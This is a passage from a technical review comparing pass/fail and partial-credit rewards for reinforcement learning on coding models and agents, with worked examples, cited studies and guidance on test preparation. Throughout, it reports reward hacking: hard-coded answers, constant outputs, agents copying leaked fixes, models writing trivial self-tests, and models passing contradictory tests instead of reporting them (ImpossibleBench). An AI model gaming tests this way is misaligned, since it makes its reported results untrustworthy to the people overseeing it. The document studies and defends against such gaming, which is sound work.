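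The half-point for compiling also did far less harm than the 0.2 that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave for printing a wrong answer. One likely reason is that the repair agent could fix 38.5% of the failures before training, so many of its groups would have contained a correct repair that scored higher than those that only compiled.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement, but the experiment changed more than the reward. The researchers trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. In their first attempt, which used a binary reward, the agent never did better than the supervised model it started from. A later attempt, which rewarded the number of checks passed, raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0% (from 44 to 57 of 89 tasks).

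The later attempt also used a better-prepared critic and a different set of training tasks, which the researchers had screened for quality. They use PPO, which relies on a critic's predictions instead of comparing rollouts in a group. In the binary run, the critic started untrained, and its predictions made the updates noisier in 30 of the 58 logged steps. A critic that poor could have made the run fail with any reward.

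Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, also report good results with partial credit. They trained a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 tasks, and it improved on all six benchmarks they tried. Their reward gives credit for each requested behaviour, provided the agent breaks nothing that already worked. They didn't train a model with a binary reward for comparison, so the improvements show that partial credit can work well at this scale, but not that it works better.

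Their tasks suggest why the pass rate may be a better guide for agents. Each task lists many separate requirements, each with its own tests. On DeepSWE, a similar benchmark, the untrained model's median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case the model built nearly everything correctly but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. A high score on such a task usually means the feature is nearly finished, whereas on a contest problem with a yes/no answer it can come from a program that never attempts the problem.

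The clearest result in favour of partial credit comes from outside programming. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to act as a retail agent in multi-turn conversations, using five random seeds for each reward. The binary reward left the model worse than before training in four of five runs, while partial credit spread evenly over the whole attempt improved it in four of five. A reward with just three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over the binary reward. The researchers conclude that partial credit helps because it provides some signal when every rollout would otherwise be scored as a failure, and that fine gradations matter little.

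This benefit might not carry over to code. The study's measure is called "assert-support", and a measure based on individual checks could favour a model trained to satisfy as many checks as possible. But the repeated runs are useful for judging the other studies. The five runs used the same reward and settings, yet their scores ranged from 0.504 to 0.608. Magistral's and Li and colleagues' comparisons found differences of about 2 points between single runs. If code training varies even a fifth as much as these five runs did, the choice of seed could easily produce a difference of that size.

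### Which reward leads to less gaming

Widespread gaming can show up in benchmark scores, as it did in Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' experiment. It didn't show up in the scores of the pass-rate models in Magistral or in Li and colleagues' comparison, so special-casing can't have replaced most of those models' genuine solutions.

Smaller amounts of gaming could go unnoticed. After training with the pass-rate reward, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still failed about 59% of its attempts at the test problems. If half of those failures were constant programs or chains of "if" statements rather than real attempts at a solution, its pass@1 would be the same.

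Li and colleagues' labels don't settle this either. Their harmful category includes programs that overfit the tests, but also slow programs and honest attempts with the wrong algorithm. The grid program that passed 84% of its tests is a slow but genuine attempt, much like the slow honest program in the prime-testing example. The judge also saw only failed programs from a run with the pass-rate reward, so it couldn't have found any full-pass exploits. There was no matching set of programs from a binary run to compare.

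Wong and colleagues have made the only direct comparison so far of gaming under pass/fail and partial-credit rewards, and they found little difference. Their comparison mainly covers exploits that pass every test, so it can't show whether partial credit encourages programs that special-case only some of the tests.

Two of the agent studies offer some indirect evidence. In one, Li, Su and colleagues tried a binary reward that depended only on whether the code compiled. The compile rate jumped early in training and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or dropped slightly. They interpret this as the agent learning shortcuts, such as commenting out the line that causes the error, though they don't report how many repairs did this. A binary reward can work poorly when its single condition is much easier to meet than the real goal.

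Yang and colleagues noticed a different problem when they rewarded the number of checks passed. With a smaller agent of 27 billion parameters, the number of turns per attempt grew out of control, which they attribute to the agent prolonging its work to pass more checks. They watched for the same growth in the 122-billion-parameter run and didn't see it. Some of the extra turns may have gone into real progress rather than gaming, and the researchers don't say how the number of turns changed under the binary reward.

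Comparing the two rewards properly would require a count of gamed programs under each, but the usual way of counting favours the pass-rate reward by missing some of the programs that game it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines the hacking rate as the share of confirmed cheats among programs that pass all the tests the model can see. It leaves out programs that fail any of those tests because they have neither solved the task nor earned the reward. That makes sense for a binary reward. But under a pass-rate reward, a program that hard-codes three of ten answers earns 0.3, so training can reinforce it even though this definition would never count it. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to check every program that earned any reward for special-casing.

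## Rewards between the two: grouped tests, gates and schedules

Some reward designs fall between rewarding each test separately and rewarding only a perfect score. A designer can give credit for passing whole sets of tests, cancel partial credit when a program breaks something that used to work, or switch from one reward to the other during training. Each design prevents some ways of gaming the pass rate, but an exploit that passes every test still gets the maximum reward under all of them.

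### Olympiad subtasks

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, gives partial credit for groups of tests rather than individual tests. Under IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025), a task is worth up to 100 points, divided among its subtasks. Each subtask has its own test cases, and a program's score for the subtask is its lowest score on any of them. A program that gives one wrong answer or times out once therefore gets zero for the whole subtask. The task score is the sum of its subtask scores.

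Each subtask has its own limits on the input. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), an account of work to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, the last subtask is usually the full problem, while some of the others amount to a much easier problem. Perfect scores are relatively rare, so contestants often aim for particular subtasks.

To turn this into a training reward, suppose the designer sorts a problem's tests into $M$ sets $T_1,\dots,T_M$ and gives set $m$ a weight $w_m$, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

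$$R_{\text{group}}(x,y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\prod_{k\in T_m}s_k(y)$$

The product is 1 if the program passes every test in the set and 0 otherwise. The grouped reward equals the binary reward when one set holds all the tests, and the pass-rate reward when each test has its own set and the weights are equal.

In the prime-testing example, suppose the five small numbers form one set and the five large numbers form another, with each set worth 0.5. The slow honest program passes the whole small set and earns 0.5. The constant program passes six tests but earns 0 because it fails on the primes in both sets. The near-miss also earns 0 because it fails on the composites in both sets. The correct program and the exploit each earn 1.

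In a group with the slow program, the near-miss and two copies of the constant program, the pass-rate reward gave only the constant programs positive advantages. With the tests grouped into two sets, GRPO gives the slow program an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. A program that guesses "Yes" or "No" at random passes all five tests in a set about once in 32 attempts, so its average reward is about 0.03 instead of 0.5. The slow program also no longer gains by printing "No" for every large input, a change that raised its pass rate from 0.5 to 0.8.

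Grouped tests can provide a signal where the binary reward provides none. Suppose 1% of rollouts pass every test and another 30% pass only the small set. With 16 independent rollouts per group, 85% of groups provide no signal under the binary reward, compared with about 0.3% when the tests are split into the two sets.

These rewards depend on how the designer groups the tests. If one set held the six composites and the other the four primes, the constant program would earn 0.5 for the first set and the slow honest program would earn nothing. Each set needs tests with different correct answers, so that no single output can pass it. It also needs a wide enough range of inputs. If the small numbers are all below 100, a program that stores the primes in that range and otherwise prints "No" passes the small set and earns 0.5, as much as the slow program. A set of public examples is easier still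 to game, because the model can copy the answers from the prompt.

Grouping tests can also discourage honest attempts at a faster method. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts use a slow method that passes only the small set of tests and earns 0.5, while one tries a fast method that earns 1 if it works and 0 if it has a bug. Under GRPO, the fast attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 or −3.87, so it must work more than half the time before training favours it. Under the binary reward, the slow programs would earn 0, and any chance of success would be enough. Making the small set worth 0.2 instead of 0.5 lowers the required success rate to 20% under RLOO, but makes no difference under GRPO, which divides out the size of the gap.

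To stop special-casing, the olympiad supplements its scoring with rules that forbid contestants to extract the test data and write programs adapted to it. Such a program counts as cheating only if it would solve significantly fewer tests on an equivalent set, such as one generated from a different random seed. The table of ten stored answers would clearly break this rule, but a reward computed from the original tests can't show that.

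A designer also needs enough hard tests to form the harder sets, and public data may not include them. Codeforces, a large contest site, cuts off the tests it displays at about 500 characters, so datasets copied from it contain only the shorter, easier ones. Hugging Face took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to seven problems, all of which had passed these public tests, and submitted them to Codeforces, where every one failed the full set of tests. The olympiad publishes its full test sets, already divided into subtasks.

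### Sorting tests by difficulty

Most training problems don't come with subtasks. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, describes a reward modelled on olympiad scoring, but with the tests grouped automatically. Several models attempt each problem many times, and Xiaomi records how often their programs pass each test. It then groups tests with similar pass rates into difficulty levels, each with its own share of the reward.

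Xiaomi designed two ways to pay for the levels. Let $v_\ell$ be the value of level $\ell$, with level 1 the easiest. In the strict scheme, a program earns $v_\ell$ only if it passes every test in that level and in all the easier ones:

$$R_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{\ell}v_\ell\,\mathbf{1}[\text{every test in levels }1,\dots,\ell\text{ passes}]$$

In the soft scheme, the tests in a level share its value equally, and the program earns a share for each test it passes:

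$$R_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{\ell}v_\ell\,\frac{\text{tests passed in level }\ell}{\text{tests in level }\ell}$$

The strict scheme is harsher than the olympiad's, because a program that fails an easy test also loses the reward for all the harder levels. The soft scheme is a weighted pass rate. It stops many easy tests from dominating the reward, but a program that hard-codes one answer still earns some reward.

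Sorting tests by pass rate may rank the tests that a lazy program passes as the easiest, a mistake that a careful person sorting by hand would avoid. Suppose the models write ten programs for the prime problem: four constant programs, three slow ones, two correct ones and one near-miss. Nine of the ten pass the small composites, six pass the small primes, six pass the large composites and three pass the large primes. If pass rate splits the tests into three levels, each worth a third of the reward, the easiest level contains only small composites, and the constant programs pass all of them.

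| Program | Pass rate | Two olympiad sets | Soft levels | Strict levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slow honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Near-miss | 0.4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Constant "No" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Full-pass exploit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The soft scheme still scores the constant program above both honest failures, though by a smaller margin than the plain pass rate does. Under the strict scheme, the constant program ties with the slow program. A designer could prevent this by including tests whose correct answers differ in every level.

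Xiaomi trained with both schemes and with a baseline that ignored difficulty, and plotted the three results in a chart. In the accompanying text, Xiaomi gives no scores and doesn't say whether either scheme reduced gaming or which one it used for the released model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 52.3% to 57.8%, but that gain reflects the whole training recipe. Li and colleagues found that a difficulty-weighted reward much like the soft scheme didn't beat the binary reward, and they didn't test anything like the strict one.

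The case for reweighting is stronger when most tests are easy, which seems to be common. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted a test as easy if more than 80% of a model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a collection of contest problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training. The share of easy tests grew as the model improved. A program can then rise above its group's average by passing a few more easy tests, without making progress on the hard ones. On Codeforces problems, Qwen3-8B scored lower when trained with the plain pass rate than with the binary reward.

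Their method, VeRPO, recalculates each test's weight from the rollouts in the current group. If $\rho_j$ is the share of programs that pass test $j$, the weight is

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-\alpha\rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j)+\delta}$$

Here $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Dividing by this count keeps a hundred easy tests from outweighing a single hard one. The numerator gives extra weight to tests that few programs pass. Wang and colleagues add a binary reward for passing the whole suite. They subtract the group's mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

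These changing weights offer some protection against constant programs, because the tests those programs pass lose weight as the programs become more common. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts always print "No" and one is the slow honest program. Nearly every rollout passes the composites and almost none passes the primes, so the primes gain weight. With $\alpha=1$ and the composites and primes in separate clusters, the slow program scores about 0.65 and the constant program 0.38. The plain pass rate would give the slow program 0.5 and the constant program 0.6.

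The same weighting increases the reward for hard-coding the answer to a rarely passed test, if the model can find that answer. In the paper's experiments, VeRPO beat the other rewards tested, including the binary reward, by up to 8.83 percentage points on pass@1. That is good evidence that reweighting can help a model solve more problems, but benchmark scores don't show how much special-casing remains.

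### A gate on existing behaviour

On tasks that change existing software, a plain pass rate can reward an agent that does nothing, since many of the tests already pass. Mehta and colleagues avoid this by treating the two kinds of test differently. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour and fail before the change. Pass-to-pass tests check behaviour that already works and must keep working. An agent whose code passes $a$ of the $n$ fail-to-pass tests earns

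$$R=\begin{cases}a/n & \text{if the code passes every pass-to-pass test}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The condition on the first line is the gate. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing earns 0.25. An agent that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 pass-to-pass tests earns 0, whereas a plain pass rate over all 112 tests would give it 0.99. The idle agent also earns 0 because it satisfies none of the requested checks.

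The gate therefore stops an agent from earning credit for a new feature while breaking an old one. It doesn't prevent special-casing within the new feature, since the agent still earns credit separately for each requested check. Mehta and colleagues guard against that by giving the agent a detailed specification but hiding the tests of the requested behaviour, so it has no visible answers to copy.

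When every rollout in a group scores 0, the gate has no effect on the update, so an agent that breaks the project gets the same zero advantage as one that leaves it alone. The gate is also sensitive to unreliable tests. If each of 100 pass-to-pass tests wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, about 10% of correct solutions will score 0.

Mehta and colleagues used this reward to train the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.7 Code. Their 1,700 tasks included 1,000 changes to real software projects. The other 700 were command-line tasks with no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward was the fraction of checks passed. The share of tasks solved rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE. Both gains narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059 and p = 0.055), but the combined result over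 the independent benchmarks is significant (p < 0.001). The DeepSWE baseline comes from a public leaderboard. When the researchers ran the model themselves before this training, it solved 26.5%, and the gain over that baseline is larger and statistically significant.

They report only this one training run, with no binary or ungated run for comparison, so the gains can't be attributed to partial credit or to the gate. Any reasonable reward might have produced much of the improvement on these tasks. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which supplied all 1,700 tasks from its own collections and has an interest in showing that they work well.

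They do offer some evidence about the gate from reading the agents' work. On one task, the untrained model stopped a website's pages from shifting as they loaded partly by deleting two components that the specification required it to keep, and the trained model kept them. But the researchers concentrated on tasks that the untrained model had failed and the trained one had solved, so their examples were bound to show improvement. Also, 84% of the untrained model's failed attempts on DeepSWE already passed every pass-to-pass test. If its attempts at the training tasks were similar, the gate seldom changed the reward.

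Gates can use other conditions too. For the prime problem, a designer could award the pass rate only to programs that correctly answer one chosen small composite and one chosen small prime. The constant program and the near-miss would score 0, and the slow program would keep its 0.5. But the program that stores the primes below 100 and otherwise prints "No" would pass this gate and score 0.8. The two olympiad sets give it only 0.5, because a program gets no credit for the large composites unless it also passes the large primes.

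### Starting with partial credit and switching to pass/fail

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used the pass rate as the reward at first, to get the model started, and then switched to the binary reward.

They tested this on DELTA, their collection of artificial programming problems. The main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories, so the model couldn't have seen it before. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours.

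Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. The researchers then trained it with GRPO in three ways, using 16 rollouts for each of 48 problems per step:

- With the binary reward alone, the model made no progress, since it almost never earned anything.
- With the pass rate alone, the reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
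- With about 100 steps of pass rate followed by the binary reward, full passes stayed below 1% for another 450 steps or so. They then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly every puzzle.

The researchers could switch while full passes were still rare. With 768 rollouts per step, a full-pass rate of 0.01% would produce one about every 13 steps, and GRPO would reinforce it strongly.

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model a strategy it previously couldn't carry out. But failing 128 times doesn't prove that a model can never succeed. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and failed every time, its average success rate could still have been about 0.02%. The early partial credit may have made a very rare solution more common instead of creating a new ability. The distinction matters little in practice, because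 the binary reward alone failed in either case.

The schedule doesn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, where the factory must add colours to the front of the tape, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never passed every test for a puzzle. The model also nearly mastered HAS without partial credit, by training on simpler puzzles and then on a related family about matching patterns, though training on an equally difficult but less similar family didn't achieve this. A designer may therefore be able to avoid partial credit when a suitable set of easier problems exists.

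Li and colleagues' version of the schedule didn't beat an all-binary run, but their models could already solve most of the training problems. In DELTA's main experiment, the binary reward had almost no full passes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues also tried the schedule on a problem family where the untrained model occasionally succeeded, and the all-binary run improved there too, but more slowly and less steadily than the scheduled run. The early phase seems most useful when full passes are too rare for the model to learn from the binary reward alone.

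### Whether special-casing survives the switch

The first phase rewards partial special-casing, just as any pass-rate reward does. After the switch, a constant program that fails some tests gets a reward of 0, but training doesn't necessarily remove it. If no program in its group passes every test, all the rewards are 0 and the update doesn't change the constant program's probability.

Suppose that by the end of the first phase 90% of a model's rollouts on a task are constant programs and one in a thousand is an honest full pass. About 98% of groups of 16 will contain no full pass and so give no training signal. The update pushes against the constant program only when a group contains an honest full pass, and it then pushes just as hard against honest attempts that fail.

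Constant programs could earn reward on the HAS puzzles, because in each test the factory must either accept or reject a robot. A factory that rejects everything passes every test where rejection is correct. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the model built such factories in the first phase. If it did, it must have largely stopped by the end, because a factory that rejects everything fails any suite that includes a robot it should accept. On PREPEND, switching to the binary reward would have left any shortcuts from the first phase in place, because there would have been no full passes to reinforce instead.

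When a training set has many kinds of problem, the model could lose its shortcuts on the problems it learns to solve but keep them on the rest. Learning to solve some problems could also weaken its shortcuts on the others, but DELTA's main experiment couldn't test this because it used only one family of puzzles.

Special-casing that covers every test is more dangerous, because the second phase rewards it in full. When the tests are public, the model can add hard-coded answers one at a time during the first phase, and its programs may contain all of them by the switch to the second. A schedule can therefore lead the model to a full-pass exploit that it might never have found under the binary reward alone.

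## Preparing the tests and checking a run for gaming

The number of tests a task needs depends on the reward. Suppose a wrong program passes each test with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It passes all of 5 tests 33% of the time ($0.8^5$) and all of 15 tests 3.5% of the time ($0.8^{15}$), so the ten extra tests cut its average binary reward by about nine-tenths. Its average pass-rate reward is 0.8 with any number of tests, and adding more only makes that reward vary less.

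Real tests do worse than this because their results are correlated. A program that wrongly treats 1 as a prime passes every test that doesn't include the number 1, however many there are. Wrong programs also differ in how many tests they pass. If half of them pass each test with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.62, the average is still 0.8, but 37% of all the wrong programs pass all of 15 tests. Even with 100 tests, about 7% pass them all, almost all from the first half. A program with a 0.98 pass rate needn't be close to correct, since the program that always answers "No" also passes about 98% of tests on random large numbers.

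More tests also mean more chances that one of them is faulty. Suppose 1% of tests have a wrong expected output:

| Number of tests | Wrong program passes all of them (if independent) | Correct program fails at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 100 | almost never | 63% |

If one of 100 tests is faulty, a correct program usually earns 0 under the binary reward but about 0.99 under the pass-rate reward. Even with the pass-rate reward, though, a program that special-cases the faulty test can still get a large advantage under GRPO.

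With a binary reward, adding tests therefore catches more wrong programs but also raises the risk that a faulty test rejects a correct one. A designer who chooses this reward has to make sure every test is right. With a pass-rate reward, a few faulty tests do less harm, and the mix of inputs matters more.

### Checking the tests before training

A sensible order for the preparation is:

1. Run a known correct solution and remove any test it fails. Then run a few known wrong programs, such as one that always prints the same answer, and see what they score.
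2. Run the correct solution several more times, to find tests whose results change from run to run.
3. Balance the expected outputs. One test for each possible answer is enough to stop a constant program from earning the binary reward, but under the pass-rate reward the answers should be about equally common.
4. Include hard inputs. Under the binary reward, one input that defeats a slow method is enough, but under the pass-rate reward the hard ones need to be numerous or carry more weight.
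5. Keep the grading tests hidden, and use different inputs for any examples in the prompt.
6. Hold some tests out of training altogether, so that they can later show whether programs that pass the training tests really work.

Xiaomi describes the first two checks in detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its October report on two models trained largely on software tasks with a binary test reward. When a task comes with a reference fix, Xiaomi runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests before and after the fix and requires the expected results in all eight reruns.

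Eight reruns catch most of the serious instability. If a suite wrongly fails a correct solution in 25% of runs, eight reruns have a 90% chance of including at least one such failure. The chance is 57% for a suite that wrongly fails 10% of runs, and 8% for one that wrongly fails 1%. Eight reruns will usually miss the 1% case, but it lowers a correct program's average reward by only 1%.

A reference solution shows that the tests accept one correct program. They may still reject other correct programs, for example if a task has several valid answers and the grader accepts only one, and they may accept wrong programs. To look for both problems, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent audit the attempts. The auditor works out what a correct solution requires, judges each attempt against that, and compares its verdicts with the test results. The tests may be missing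 something if it judges a passing solution wrong, and may be too strict if it judges a failing solution correct. Four attempts will usually miss rare problems. If a wrong solution passes in 5% of attempts at a task, it has about a 19% chance of appearing among the four.

Hiding the tests doesn't help if the answer is available somewhere else. In Xiaomi's early experiments, some agents asked to repair an old version of a software package installed a newer release and copied the fix from it. Others downloaded the corrected file from the project's website or looked up the discussion of the bug. Xiaomi cut off network access and deleted later versions from the project history, along with logs and leftover files that could reveal the solution. It then had a "hack agent" search the environments for remaining leaks. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen during training, and Xiaomi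 repeated the clean-up until the agent could no longer exploit any environment.

During training, Xiaomi also had another agent check many of the coding tasks by comparing the attempts in each group that contained both passes and failures. If the agent confirmed that a passing attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, Xiaomi set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the advantages. The update then discourages the hack, whereas Wong and colleagues only left hacks out of the update.

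Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both of Xiaomi's models. That is a good result for a run of this size, but with about 25,000 rollouts per step, it could still mean up to 500 hacks per step. The figure also counts only hacks that Xiaomi detected. Xiaomi reports no matching run without these defences, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

### What better tests changed in training

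Problems in public datasets often have too few tests for the binary reward. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026, AAAI) examined TACO, a large collection of contest problems. They have about 64 tests on average, but roughly 40% have five or fewer.

Themis generates new tests in three steps. A language model first writes a validator, a short program that checks whether an input is within the problem's limits. It then writes a generator that produces ordinary, extreme and complex inputs. Finally, the system discards the inputs that the validator rejects and runs a known correct solution on the rest to get the expected outputs. The language model never supplies the expected outputs, which removes one common source of faulty tests. The filtering is necessary because it removed between a quarter and half of the generated tests, depending on the model.

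To measure the quality of the tests, Ye and colleagues had models of different sizes write wrong programs and counted how many each test suite caught. TACO's own tests caught 89.3%, and suites generated with DeepSeek-R1 caught 95.6%.

Running all the generated tests during training would be slow, so the researchers cut each suite to about 20. They chose tests that exposed errors in wrong programs, added the longest and shortest inputs, and filled the remaining places at random. The smaller suites still caught 94.7%. (DeepCoder kept only the 15 longest inputs.) These detection rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same kind of model-written wrong programs to choose the tests and to evaluate them.

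Four versions of Qwen2.5-7B each scored higher on LiveCodeBench when trained with the Themis tests than with TACO's, by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The training setup largely followed DeepCoder's. Gaps this small could come from chance in any one pair of runs, though all four are in the same direction.

A second experiment used KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weaker tests. When the researchers trained a model on 10,000 randomly chosen problems, its average reward quickly approached 1, but its LiveCodeBench score barely moved:

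| Training data | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.9% |
| KodCode, random problems | 16.4% |
| KodCode, without easy problems or those with too few tests | 17.5% |
| KodCode, filtered in the same way, with Themis tests | 19.4% |

They blame wrong programs that passed the tests and so left many groups with no training signal. But easy problems would have the same effect even with perfect tests, and the filter removed both easy problems and those with few tests. The last row is better evidence for the value of good tests, because the tests were most of what changed there.

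### When the model writes its own tests

None of this preparation works if the model being trained can choose the tests. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to solve short Python problems by first writing ten tests and then writing a program. Its reward for the program was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length.

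The researchers did give the model a reason to write good tests. Another language model checked whether each test was valid and correct, and its score became a separate reward with a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. It didn't check whether the tests covered the problem. (Gemini could already solve most of these problems, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.)

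For the first 300 to 400 steps, training appeared to work, and the programs had fewer obvious mistakes. But the model's tests were already becoming narrower. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, all the test inputs were single words or empty. By about step 500, the model was typically writing one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, all ten tests gave the program the list `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]` and expected the same list back, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. Its training reward was high, but its score on tests it hadn't written stayed low. All ten runs, with different random seeds, followed this general pattern.

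A binary reward wouldn't have prevented this, because a program that passes one test also passes ten copies of it and earns 1 under either reward. In fact, the binary reward gives the model more reason to repeat a test. Suppose its programs pass each test with probability 0.8:

| Tests the model writes | Average pass-rate reward | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tests | 0.80 | 0.11 |
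| One test repeated ten times | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Repetition alone raises the average binary reward more than sevenfold but doesn't raise the average pass-rate reward, which the model can increase only by choosing an easier test. The binary reward is usually stricter because passing many different tests is hard, but here the model controls how different the tests are.

Farquhar and colleagues' solution was to stop the program's reward from influencing the test-writing step, so that only the judge's score trained the model to write tests. The model earned a lower training reward, but its programs did much better on the separate tests. The researchers point out that this doesn't prevent ordinary special-casing in the second step, because the model can see the tests.

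When the model has to write tests, a simpler safeguard is to remove duplicate tests and to grade its programs on other tests as well. CURE grades programs on the dataset's own tests, so the model would gain little by repeating a trivial test ten times.

### Warning signs during training

The average reward isn't enough to reveal gaming, since it rises whether the model is learning to solve the problems or to exploit the tests. The grader should also save each program and its result on every test. Different signs matter for the two rewards:

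| Reward | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Full passes jump suddenly | The model has learned a new method |
| Binary | Programs pass the training tests but fail held-out ones | Ordinary bugs that the training tests miss |
| Pass rate | The average rises while full passes stay flat | Real progress on problems that are still too hard |
| Pass rate | Many programs give the same output for every input | A bug that always leads to the same branch |
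| Pass rate | Scores bunch at the share of tests that are easy | Honest programs that are too slow for large inputs |

A sudden jump in full passes is a reason to look at the programs, but it doesn't prove that the model is cheating. Sun and colleagues saw a jump that came from real learning when they trained a model to solve Manufactoria puzzles. Reading a random sample of the new passes is usually the quickest way to find out whether they are exploits. If 5% of them are, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only 1% are, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.

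Held-out tests can check far more programs than a person can read. A program that only looks up stored answers fails nearly all of these tests, and a wrong program that passes each independent test with probability 0.8 fails at least one of ten 89% of the time. Some programs that don't game the training tests will also fail held-out ones, so it is useful to track how the held-out failure rate changes during training among programs that pass the training tests. If it rises along with the reward, the model is probably learning something specific to the training tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that do machine learning. Its tasks contain a shortcut that works on the public data but not on the held-out data, so a large gap between the public and held-out scores suggests that the agent used the shortcut.

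Some gaming leaves no such gap because the program's outputs are correct. An agent that copies a published fix passes any reasonable held-out test of the repair. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports another example in models that write programs for graphics processors. The models were supposed to write the calculation themselves in a language called Triton. Instead, they often called a ready-made PyTorch function and passed the tests because the outputs matched.

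Woo and colleagues added a check of the code itself, using fixed rules and a language model as a judge. With this check, the share of tasks that AutoTriton, a specialised model, solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 87% to 57% on single operations and from 94% to 1% on combinations of operations. Training isn't the only cause of the drop, because the share for an untrained Qwen3-8B also fell from 56% to 0% on the combinations. If a task restricts how a program may reach its answer, the grader has to examine the code, whether the reward is pass/fail or partial-credit.

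For a pass-rate run, full passes should be plotted on the same graph as the average reward. In the Agnostics experiment with staged credit, a count of full passes alone would not have shown the growing number of programs that printed a fixed "0". The grader can detect these programs with little computation by counting the distinct outputs each one produces on tests with different correct answers.

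The distribution of scores is also more useful than the average. In the prime-testing example, a cluster at 0.6 would suggest programs that always answer "No", and one at 0.5 would suggest slow programs. If the suite had five composites, both kinds of program would score 0.5, and you could tell them apart only by looking at the individual test results.

Software agents can show other signs of gaming. Xiaomi compared training runs with and without an agent grading the quality of passing solutions. Without this grading, attempts grew much longer. Audits of models trained without it also found more code that hid errors, weakened checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Much of this code is less blatant than a table of stored answers, but the models wrote it to improve their chances of passing the tests.

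### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) checks for gaming more directly. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. The "one-off" version makes one expected value wrong, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The model being tested is instructed to follow the written task and to stop and report any flawed tests, so if its program passes the altered tests, the model must have broken the instructions.

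In the prime-testing example, this method distinguishes two programs that get the same score under both rewards. Suppose the designer changes the expected answer for 91 from "No" to "Yes" and shows the model the tests. The correct program now passes nine of the ten tests, while a program that looks up each answer in a table copied from the tests still passes all ten.

Models often cheated on the software tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5's one-off rate was 2.9%. These are all 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

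The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest. Anyone using the benchmark to compare a model before and after training should therefore use the same prompt both times.

Zhong and colleagues tested several ways to reduce cheating, and two are directly relevant to preparing a training environment:

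- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. The written task probably has to specify more when the model can't consult the tests.
- Making the tests read-only restored the models' performance on the original tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent special-casing.

When models were allowed to report a flawed task and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. During training, such reports could help a designer find faulty tests. But if a report gets a reward of 0 and special-casing the faulty test gets 1, training will teach the model not to report them.

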